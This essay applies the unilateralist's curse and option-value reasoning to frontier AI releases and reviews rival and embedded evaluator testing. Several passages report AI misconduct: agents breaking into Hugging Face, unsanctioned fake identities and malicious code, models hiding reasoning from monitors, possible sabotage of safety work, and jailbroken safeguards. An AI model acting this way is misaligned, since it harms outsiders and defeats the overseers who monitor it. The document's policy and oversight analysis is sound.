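# Joint testing and joint decisions on irreversible frontier AI actions

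## Why separate decisions lead to too much risk-taking

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, called frontier models. Each developer largely decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Some of these decisions are irreversible actions, meaning that nobody can feasibly undo their main effects. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

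If several developers can each take an irreversible step alone, it happens as soon as one of them judges it worthwhile, even if the others disagree. The group will then act too often, even when every member is careful and means well. Philosophers call this tendency the unilateralist's curse. A joint decision procedure is meant to counter it by making a risky step depend on more than one developer's judgement. How much such a procedure can help depends on how badly separate decisions turn out, which a simple model can quantify.

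### The model and the five developers

The standard account comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In two of its historical cases, the outcome depended on whoever had the most favourable view of the action. In the first, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, but nobody had done so successfully. That year a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, remarking that they could do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. In the second, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was contributing to the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave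 open whether the magazine was wrong.

Their model has *N* agents, any one of whom can take some action. The action has a true value *V*, which measures its contribution to the common good and is the same whoever acts. Nobody sees *V*. Each agent sees *V* plus a random error of its own, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the resulting estimate is above zero. Now suppose the action is harmful, so that *V* is negative. A single agent acts by mistake when its error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero. Call the probability of that *p*. All *N* agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that somebody acts is

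P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose five developers can each take an action with a true value of −1, such as publishing weights that will do more harm than good. Each developer's error in estimating that value follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A developer acts if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time, compared with 16% if a single equally competent company were in charge of the decision.

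The group takes too much risk because it acts on its highest estimate, even though none of the five has become more reckless. The five estimates scatter around −1, but the highest of them averages about +0.16, which wrongly favors acting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that auctions have the same structure. The winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated what the goods were worth, which economists call the winner's curse.

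The 58% figure depends a good deal on the assumptions. It would be 29% with two developers and 82% with ten. Among five developers, an action with a true value of −2 would go ahead only 11% of the time, and one with a value of −0.5 would go ahead 84% of the time, so the curse has the most effect on actions that are harmful but not obviously so. If all five developers were biased towards optimism by half a unit, the chance of going ahead would rise from 16% to 31% for each developer and from 58% to 84% for the group.

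The 58% also depends on the developers' errors being independent. Developers who rely on the same tests and published research will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where all five share one error, they act together or not at all, and the 58% falls back to 16%. But developers who share an error also can't catch it in each other's judgments.

### Honest mistakes and racing

The curse arises in this model even though nobody is greedy, which separates it from the more familiar worry that competition drives AI companies to cut corners. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses when profit-seeking firms would slow down unprompted. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to advance. Once the leader's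 capabilities pass a safety threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only equilibrium when that risk is low, but stops being an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. Firms that race in this model know the risk exactly and do so because it is profitable.

Ending the race between AI developers would not remove the unilateralist's curse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, notes that even purely altruistic firms with imperfect knowledge would take more harmful actions as their number grew. In practice the two problems occur together, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the curse as one of the dangers of racing.

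Racing also makes the model less realistic, because the model assumes that it makes no difference who acts, and to a company it makes a great deal of difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rivals' may even think a risky step is better if it takes that step first. On this count, 58% could well be too low for real AI companies, although shared errors have the opposite effect. The figure is an illustration and should not be read as a forecast.

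### Would sensible developers correct for it?

Bostrom and colleagues assume that each agent naively takes its own estimate at face value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later commentary, shows how much their result depends on this assumption. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and one of the five developers has a favourable estimate. Its choice makes a difference only if the other four hold back. If those four act whenever their own estimates are favourable, their holding back means that four estimates as reliable as its own are unfavourable. The chance that the action is good is then below 1%, so the developer should hold back too.

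But if every developer stays silent for this reason, they can no longer infer each other's views from silence, and a developer with a favourable estimate is right to trust it again. The solution is for each agent to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the commentary's example, fifteen agents have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each acts on a favourable one with a probability of about 15%. A harmful action then goes ahead in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% for naive agents. However, a good action fails to happen in about 18% of cases, which would be very rare among naive agents.

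Agents who have graded estimates, rather than only a yes or no, can do better by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for agents who face a typical mix of good and bad actions. With two agents, an estimate should exceed 0.54 before anyone acts on it, and with four it should exceed 1. If the five developers adopted a threshold of 1, the harmful action would go ahead 11% of the time instead of 58%, and an action worth +1 would still go ahead 97% of the time. They could do this without communicating, but they would need to know how many rivals could act, how large everyone's errors tend to be, and that the rivals were using the same threshold.

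People do not seem to reason this way unprompted. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments. Some were economic games with members of the public, and others presented hypothetical scenarios to doctors, judges, elected policymakers and AI researchers. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of one of the games, describes how that game works. A reward lies in one of two boxes. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, in which case everyone gets box B. Each player has a private clue of known reliability and decides alone.

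Across the experiments, Lewis and colleagues found that people usually forced the outcome too often. They acted when their own information made the action look only slightly better than the alternative, and took too little account of what others might know. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad result reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well, since it has few developers and very high stakes. But the participants were individuals, whereas a company spreads the blame for a bad decision over a board, a management team and a safety department. It would therefore be unwise to rely on fear of blame in place of a bar of 1.

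The curse is also less worrying where society already has later checks that can catch a mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) imagines a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. He argues that the researcher should pass it on, even knowing that rivals might have rejected it, because it will go through years of trials designed to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no later stage will catch the mistake, which he expects for rare but extreme harms, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He said future AI fits all three descriptions. Governments have since begun to regulate AI, but his argument still holds for irreversible actions because checks made after publication would be too late.

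### Remedies, and the case against conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule, the principle of conformity: someone who can act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. Agents can follow it individually, by raising their own bar for acting, or collectively, in two ways. They can share their data and reasoning to try to reach agreement, though this takes time and effort, is sometimes dangerous in itself, and often fails to resolve the disagreement. Or they can leave the decision to the group, by obeying existing institutions, holding a majority vote, or even letting one member decide for all. The slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought", since nobody has to change their mind. A single decision-maker can be chosen arbitrarily. If the tallest of the five chief executives decided alone, the chance of the harmful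 action would drop from 58% to 16%. In the paper's own five-agent calculations, a majority vote did even better, coming close to the results of agents who knew the true value.

They also admit that history does not clearly favour conformity. Much of what now counts as progress began with people who defied most of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, though most others with access presumably thought that nobody should. Perhaps people remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also consider the possibility that defiance really has done more good than harm. If mankind was lucky, the principle stands. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference to authority, and that deference persists, removing the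 curse alone could make things worse. They add that better coordination helps any group that coordinates, including a cartel of mafia bosses.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, raises a related difficulty. If 90% of a population takes its opinion from a single guru, the majority view reflects only one judgement, while the dissenting 10% may hold several independent ones. A head count would then favour the wrong side.

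These objections have some force against a general ethic of conformity, but less against a procedure confined to a few irreversible steps by AI developers. Investors and competition mostly push these companies to go ahead, so it's hard to see what excess of caution the curse would correct. The worry about giving more power to an already powerful group still applies, since the developers are such a group.

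### False approval and false refusal

Ellsberg's case shows that a group can also err by doing nothing. A false approval lets a harmful action go ahead, while a false refusal blocks one that would have done more good than harm. The 58% is a rate of false approval. Forbidding everything would bring it to zero, but would also block every good action.

Separate decisions produce almost no false refusals. If the action is worth +1, each developer wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but the action is lost only if all five hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. If each of the five has a veto instead, the harmful action almost never goes ahead, but at least one developer blocks the good one 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

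The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) they compared an organisation in which either of two reviewers can approve a project with one in which both must. With reviewers as accurate as the five developers, the results are these:

| | Good project goes ahead | Bad project goes ahead |
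|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can approve | 97% | 29% |
| Both must approve | 71% | 3% |

Requiring both approvals lowers the two rates by the same amount, about 27 percentage points. Whether it is worth doing therefore depends on how common and damaging the bad projects are compared with how common and valuable the good ones are. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), examines the same two errors in committees.

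One reason to lean towards refusing irreversible actions is that a developer can propose a refused release again in six months with better evidence, but nobody can take back an approved one. Delay also does harm, however, for instance to researchers who need the weights for safety work, and members will soon leave a procedure that refuses nearly everything. Better evidence can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, whereas changing whose consent is required mostly reduces one by increasing the other. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires looking at both error rates.

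Any joint decision procedure has to specify which actions it covers, what evidence the participants will use, who decides, and by what rule. Its decisions also have to be enforceable, because otherwise a developer could ignore a refusal and go ahead anyway.

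## Deciding which actions need a joint decision

Joint decisions take time, and developers who had to consult their rivals about every step would soon stop doing so. They should reserve joint decisions for actions that nobody can undo before serious harm occurs, that mostly harm people outside the company, and that one developer can take alone. If an action lacks one of these features, something else usually limits the risk. A developer can correct a reversible mistake on its own. It has good reason to avoid mistakes that mainly hurt its own business. If it needs other companies' help to act, those companies already have a say.

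### A test for irreversibility

It is more useful to rank actions by how difficult or expensive it would be to restore the earlier state than to sort them into reversible and irreversible, because strictly speaking nobody can undo anything. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. The scale runs from losses like a cleared forest, which people can replant at some expense, to deaths, which nobody can reverse. Permanence also matters only when the loss is large, which is why nobody thinks losing a wisdom tooth calls for special precautions.

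For a frontier AI action, the test comes down to five questions:

1. Can anyone undo the action, and who would have to do it?
2. What would undoing it cost?
3. How much harm would occur before anyone noticed?
4. Would the harm fall mainly on outsiders?
5. Could one developer cause it alone?

An action that the developer can reverse in an hour is very different from one that can be reversed only if thousands of strangers delete a file. It also matters whether the effects fade once the developer stops or somebody has to repair them, a distinction that *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* draws. Switching off a chatbot ends its bad advice but does not remove a computer virus that it helped to write. It is easy to forget to ask how soon anyone would notice the harm. An off switch is of little use if most of the harm happens before anyone has a reason to press it.

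### The value of waiting

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. In the classic paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) give an example that Sunstein describes as a choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging. The authorities can still log the forest later if they preserve it, but they cannot reverse a decision to log. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because they can use whatever they learn in the meantime. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) found the same effect in planning a ring road that threatened public forests around Paris. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind risk.

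Suppose an action gains 10 with a probability of 95% and loses 100 with a probability of 5%. Acting now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so a developer that looks only at the average would go ahead. But suppose the developer can wait, which loses 1, and find out for certain whether it faces the bad case. It then acts only in the good case, and the expected value of waiting is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Waiting is still better than acting now if it reveals only 60% of bad cases. The missed cases reduce the expected value by 0.4 × 5 = 2, which leaves 9.5 − 2 − 1 = 6.5.

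The result changes if the developer can reverse the action fast enough to cap the loss at 10. Acting now is then worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0, which is better than waiting.

| | Loss of 100 | Loss capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Wait, and catch every bad case | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait, and catch 60% of bad cases | 6.5 | 8.3 |

With the other numbers unchanged, waiting becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 20 if the developer catches every bad case, or about 33 if it catches 60% of them. The conclusion is just as sensitive to the 5% probability of a bad case. If that probability were 1%, acting now and waiting for perfect information would both be worth 8.9. Two developers who put the risk at 5% and 0.5% will therefore disagree about whether to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to this kind of analysis, cites a study of Costa Rican forests which similarly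 found that the value of waiting was real but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary costs and benefits correctly.

If the imperfect test also gave false alarms that led the developer to abandon more than about one good action in five, acting now would again be the better choice.

Waiting is also pointless if there is nothing to learn. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone acted. That is only partly true of AI, since some weaknesses appear only when many people use a model. In such cases, a small, reversible step can teach more than waiting. But developers can learn from each other from the start. If five companies have each formed an independent estimate of the same action, a company that asks the other four learns something immediately. A joint decision can therefore be worth a delay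 even when no further tests are planned.

The same example shows why it matters who bears the harm. Suppose the developer keeps the whole gain and alone bears the downside of waiting, but outsiders bear nine-tenths of the loss. The developer then stands to lose only 10. Acting now is worth 9.0 to it, and it has no reason to wait, although waiting would be better for everyone combined.

The benefit of waiting also depends on whether others can act in the meantime. If there is a 50% chance that another developer takes the same step during the wait, the value of waiting for perfect information falls from 8.5 to 6.0. Waiting is still better than acting now, but the group loses much of the benefit.

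### Hosting a model and publishing its weights

Most frontier models are hosted: they run on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users reach them over the internet. An episode in June 2026 showed how quickly a company can withdraw such a model. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order that used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It announced the shutdown that night. Both models were back on July 1, although Mythos was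 not yet available to all its earlier partners.

Switching off a model does not undo what people have already done with it. They keep its answers, including any software flaws it found and any attack code it wrote. A rival may have collected enough answers to train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. A recall is also disruptive, and the company able to switch off the model may not agree that it should. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports Anthropic's complaint that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

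The episode is weaker evidence about how soon anyone would notice serious misuse. The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, which suggests that the bypass posed little danger.

A developer can also keep early losses small by releasing a hosted model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. A staged release like this is close to the capped loss in the example, and it provides information that waiting alone would not. Most hosted releases therefore do not need a joint decision, unless the model could do irreparable damage within days, before its developer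 understood what was happening.

Publishing weights is different because nobody can recall the copies. The developer also can no longer repair its safeguards. After the June episode, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic could do this because every request passed through systems it controlled. People who run downloaded weights on their own computers can leave out such a filter, and they can train the model further so that it stops refusing requests.

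A joint procedure should cover the release of model weights only when they would give the public a dangerous capability it does not already have. If equally capable weights are already public, releasing another set adds little danger. Anthropic has proposed a similar test for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It would judge them partly by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools.

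A dangerous scientific finding is at least as hard to take back, as the *Progressive* magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb illustrated. Sometimes a single sentence is enough to pass it on. This makes a joint decision harder to organise, because consulting four rivals means telling at least some of their staff. Developers can announce that a finding exists without revealing the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a December 2026 joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography. But even knowing that something is possible helps others look for it. Secrecy also achieves less if other researchers are about to make the same discovery.

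### Steps inside the company

A procedure that covered only releases would miss some of the most powerful models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

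Models that were not on sale have already harmed outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. A developer can in principle stop an internal model at once, but it has to notice the problem first, and Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it.

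Internal use is also part of ordinary work, so it is hard to say which uses should need a joint decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data. Requiring rivals' consent for each such use would be impractical. Developers could instead agree on tests that a model must pass before it gets wide access to company systems or the internet, and require a joint decision if it fails.

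The line is harder still to draw when AI does AI research. Anthropic disclosed that, as of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. No single decision led to this figure. A company can be able to reverse each small step and still reach a point where its staff no longer understand the research well enough to correct it. The worst case is a model that secretly sabotages safety work or trains its successor to share its aims.

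The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that checks after the fact don't help against a failure that nobody can survive or repair. One of its proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. A joint procedure could adopt such a rule and require consent only for exceptions. A model's age is easy to check, but auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research.

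Starting a large training run looks more reversible, because the developer can stop the run and delete the results. It cannot recover the money, but that loss is mostly its own. The danger to outsiders comes after training. Theft of the finished weights would create much the same problem as publishing them, and a company that has spent billions on a model will be under pressure to use it. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

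A developer can also enlarge a run in stages and test the model as it goes. Economists have disagreed about whether the case for waiting, which holds for all-or-nothing choices, also holds for choices about how much to do. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it usually does and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Their argument supports enlarging a run cautiously, but it gives little reason to make rivals vote on whether the run starts.

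### When delay does harm too

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein warns that precautions against one irreversible harm often bring another, and the OECD's guide notes that damage from climate change builds up while governments wait for better evidence. With AI, the most obvious losses are lives that a developer might have saved by moving faster.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to formulate the unilateralist's curse, compares building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). If success raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone were below 97%. But Bostrom finds that waiting is often better than launching at once, because safety can improve in the meantime.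 The best delay in his model is typically no more than a few years, and it is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

These calculations count only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that they leave out future generations, that most people would refuse such a gamble for a longer life, and that nobody has asked for their consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse this way of counting.

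Even on this count, the argument does not rule out short delays. About 5 million people die in a month, or 0.06% of the world's population. If a month's wait postponed every cure by a month, it would still save lives on balance as long as it cut the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Most joint decisions would lead to far fewer deaths than that. For example, medical researchers can go on using a hosted model while developers discuss whether to publish its weights. In the numerical example, lost lives and other harms from delay raise the loss from waiting above 1, but waiting for perfect information remains worthwhile until that loss reaches 5.

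The other worry is that a developer that waits alone may fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of its cyber capabilities, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. If all five developers wait together, none loses ground to the others, so this worry is partly an argument for deciding jointly.

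The objection is stronger when it concerns companies outside the procedure, particularly in China. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced technology to steal. It also suggests relaxing the limits if China speeds up. This answer is reasonable for short delays but gets weaker as a delay goes on and the American lead runs out.

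The table sorts the six actions on this basis. The classifications for work inside companies are the least certain, because outsiders know least about that work and the risky step is often hard to separate from ordinary work.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Placing | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | No, once others have copies | Joint decision if the weights add a dangerous capability that is not already public | Very sure |
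| Publishing a dangerous finding | No | Joint decision, with as few people as possible told the details | Sure that it is irreversible; less sure that consultation is safe |
| Letting AI run AI research | At first, but perhaps not after staff lose track of the work | Agreed limits, with a joint decision on exceptions | Moderately sure; there is no obvious place to draw the line |
| Using a model only inside the company | Usually, if staff notice in time | Shared tests, with a joint decision if the model fails them | Moderately sure |
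| Starting a large training run | Yes, apart from the money, unless someone steals the weights | The developer's own decision, with notice to the others and agreed security | Not very sure; it depends on security and on later pressure to use the model |
| Releasing a hosted model | Access, yes; what users have already obtained, no | The developer's own decision, in stages, unless a few days of misuse could do irreparable damage | Fairly sure |

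## Testing by outside evaluators, rival companies and governments

When five developers decide together whether one of them may publish a model's weights, the other four know the model mainly from what its owner has told them. A shared test gives all five the same evidence. An evaluator they all accept tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping someone make a virus, checks how well its safeguards hold, and reports the results before the decision. Companies and governments have run such tests before deployment for several years, but nearly always to inform a single developer's choice.

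A good test could greatly reduce the risk of a wrong decision. In the five-developer example, at least one developer takes the harmful action 58% of the time. If a good test halved the typical error in their estimates, each developer would wrongly act only about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one acted would fall to 11%. Every developer would still be free to act alone. Under the strictest rule, which gives every developer a veto, the same improvement would cut the chance that somebody blocks a good action worth +1 from 58% to 11%. Both reductions assume that the test is sound and that the remaining errors are independent.

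An ordinary pre-release test is much more modest. In September 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its staff had ten business days of access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the company's servers. They gave the model five tasks to gauge how much it could speed up AI research. METR worked unpaid and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR did not try to establish whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic kept the decision to release the model.

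### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first joint evaluation of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models are now several generations old. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that filters would not block the other's test questions.

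OpenAI tested whether a model follows its developer's rules when a user tries to override them, whether users can get it to bypass its safeguards (jailbreaking), whether it makes up facts, and whether it schemes against the people it works for. The Claude models followed the rules well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. They declined to answer up to 70% of the factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong.

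Anthropic relied more on long simulated situations in which a model had a chance to do something harmful. VentureBeat reports that o3 was better aligned in these tests than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse because they were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Anthropic argued that companies should share information about such tests because there are far too many possible scenarios for one team to explore.

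That is a good argument for letting rivals test each other, and it helps that Anthropic published results unflattering to its own model. But the exercise could not have stopped a mistaken release, because all six models were already on the market. Each company had also designed its tests for its own models, so direct comparisons were unreliable.

Extending the exercise to unreleased models would be harder because a developer would have to give a competitor an early look at its next product, and the competitor would profit from any fault that delayed the launch. A tester with no product of its own avoids both problems.

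METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR sent each company a private report and published a single report on all four, containing only details that the companies had approved. The pilot is the closest anyone has come to a common test. To support a joint decision, such a test would need to take place before the step being decided on, and every participant would need to see the findings about the company proposing that step.

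### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late to catch harm from models a company is still using only internally. Much also depends on whether the company monitors its models properly, which nobody can find out through an API. Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose long before any final test. Apollo markets itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the example supports it.

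Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access it began giving a METR team in October 2026 as similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its four assessors are METR, Apollo, and two AI research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal:

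| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, close to an employee's access | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody confirms | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

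EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works on company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research has some sensible protections. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot.

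METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to consultancy than to an outside check.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of the six-week pilot. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives the committee evidence it might not otherwise get, but if four rival developers had to decide about the same model, they would not see that evidence.

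OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's, but Transluce says the access it has does not compare. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to messages matters because an outsider limited to approved documents and people can only investigate problems that the company already knows to include.

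### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what a well-informed outsider can add. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working from the internal version of the report. They had not yet received the new embedded access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did not use it.

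Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

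METR had already reached a similar view that spring about a different danger, that a model might automate AI research. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. But it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

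In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A joint procedure should therefore ask evaluators for their reasons as well as their verdict. Five developers who heard only that METR agreed the risk was low might reasonably approve the next model too. If they knew that METR agreed because of the current models' limits, they would see that its conclusion could stop being true once models became much more capable.

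Sharing those reasons with competitors is difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could speed up other developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

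There was a serious reason for the refusal. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. An explanation of how to achieve this would be valuable to any rival and might well make the race more dangerous. But a joint decision requires convincing those rivals.

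The best compromise is probably for the evaluator to see everything and give the other developers its conclusions, its confidence in them and a description of what it had to leave out. Those developers would then rely heavily on the evaluator's independence, which critics already question. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR itself admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR's reviews have been critical enough to suggest that these ties have not silenced it. The argument about authority is stronger, because an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to avoid some disputes with the developer.

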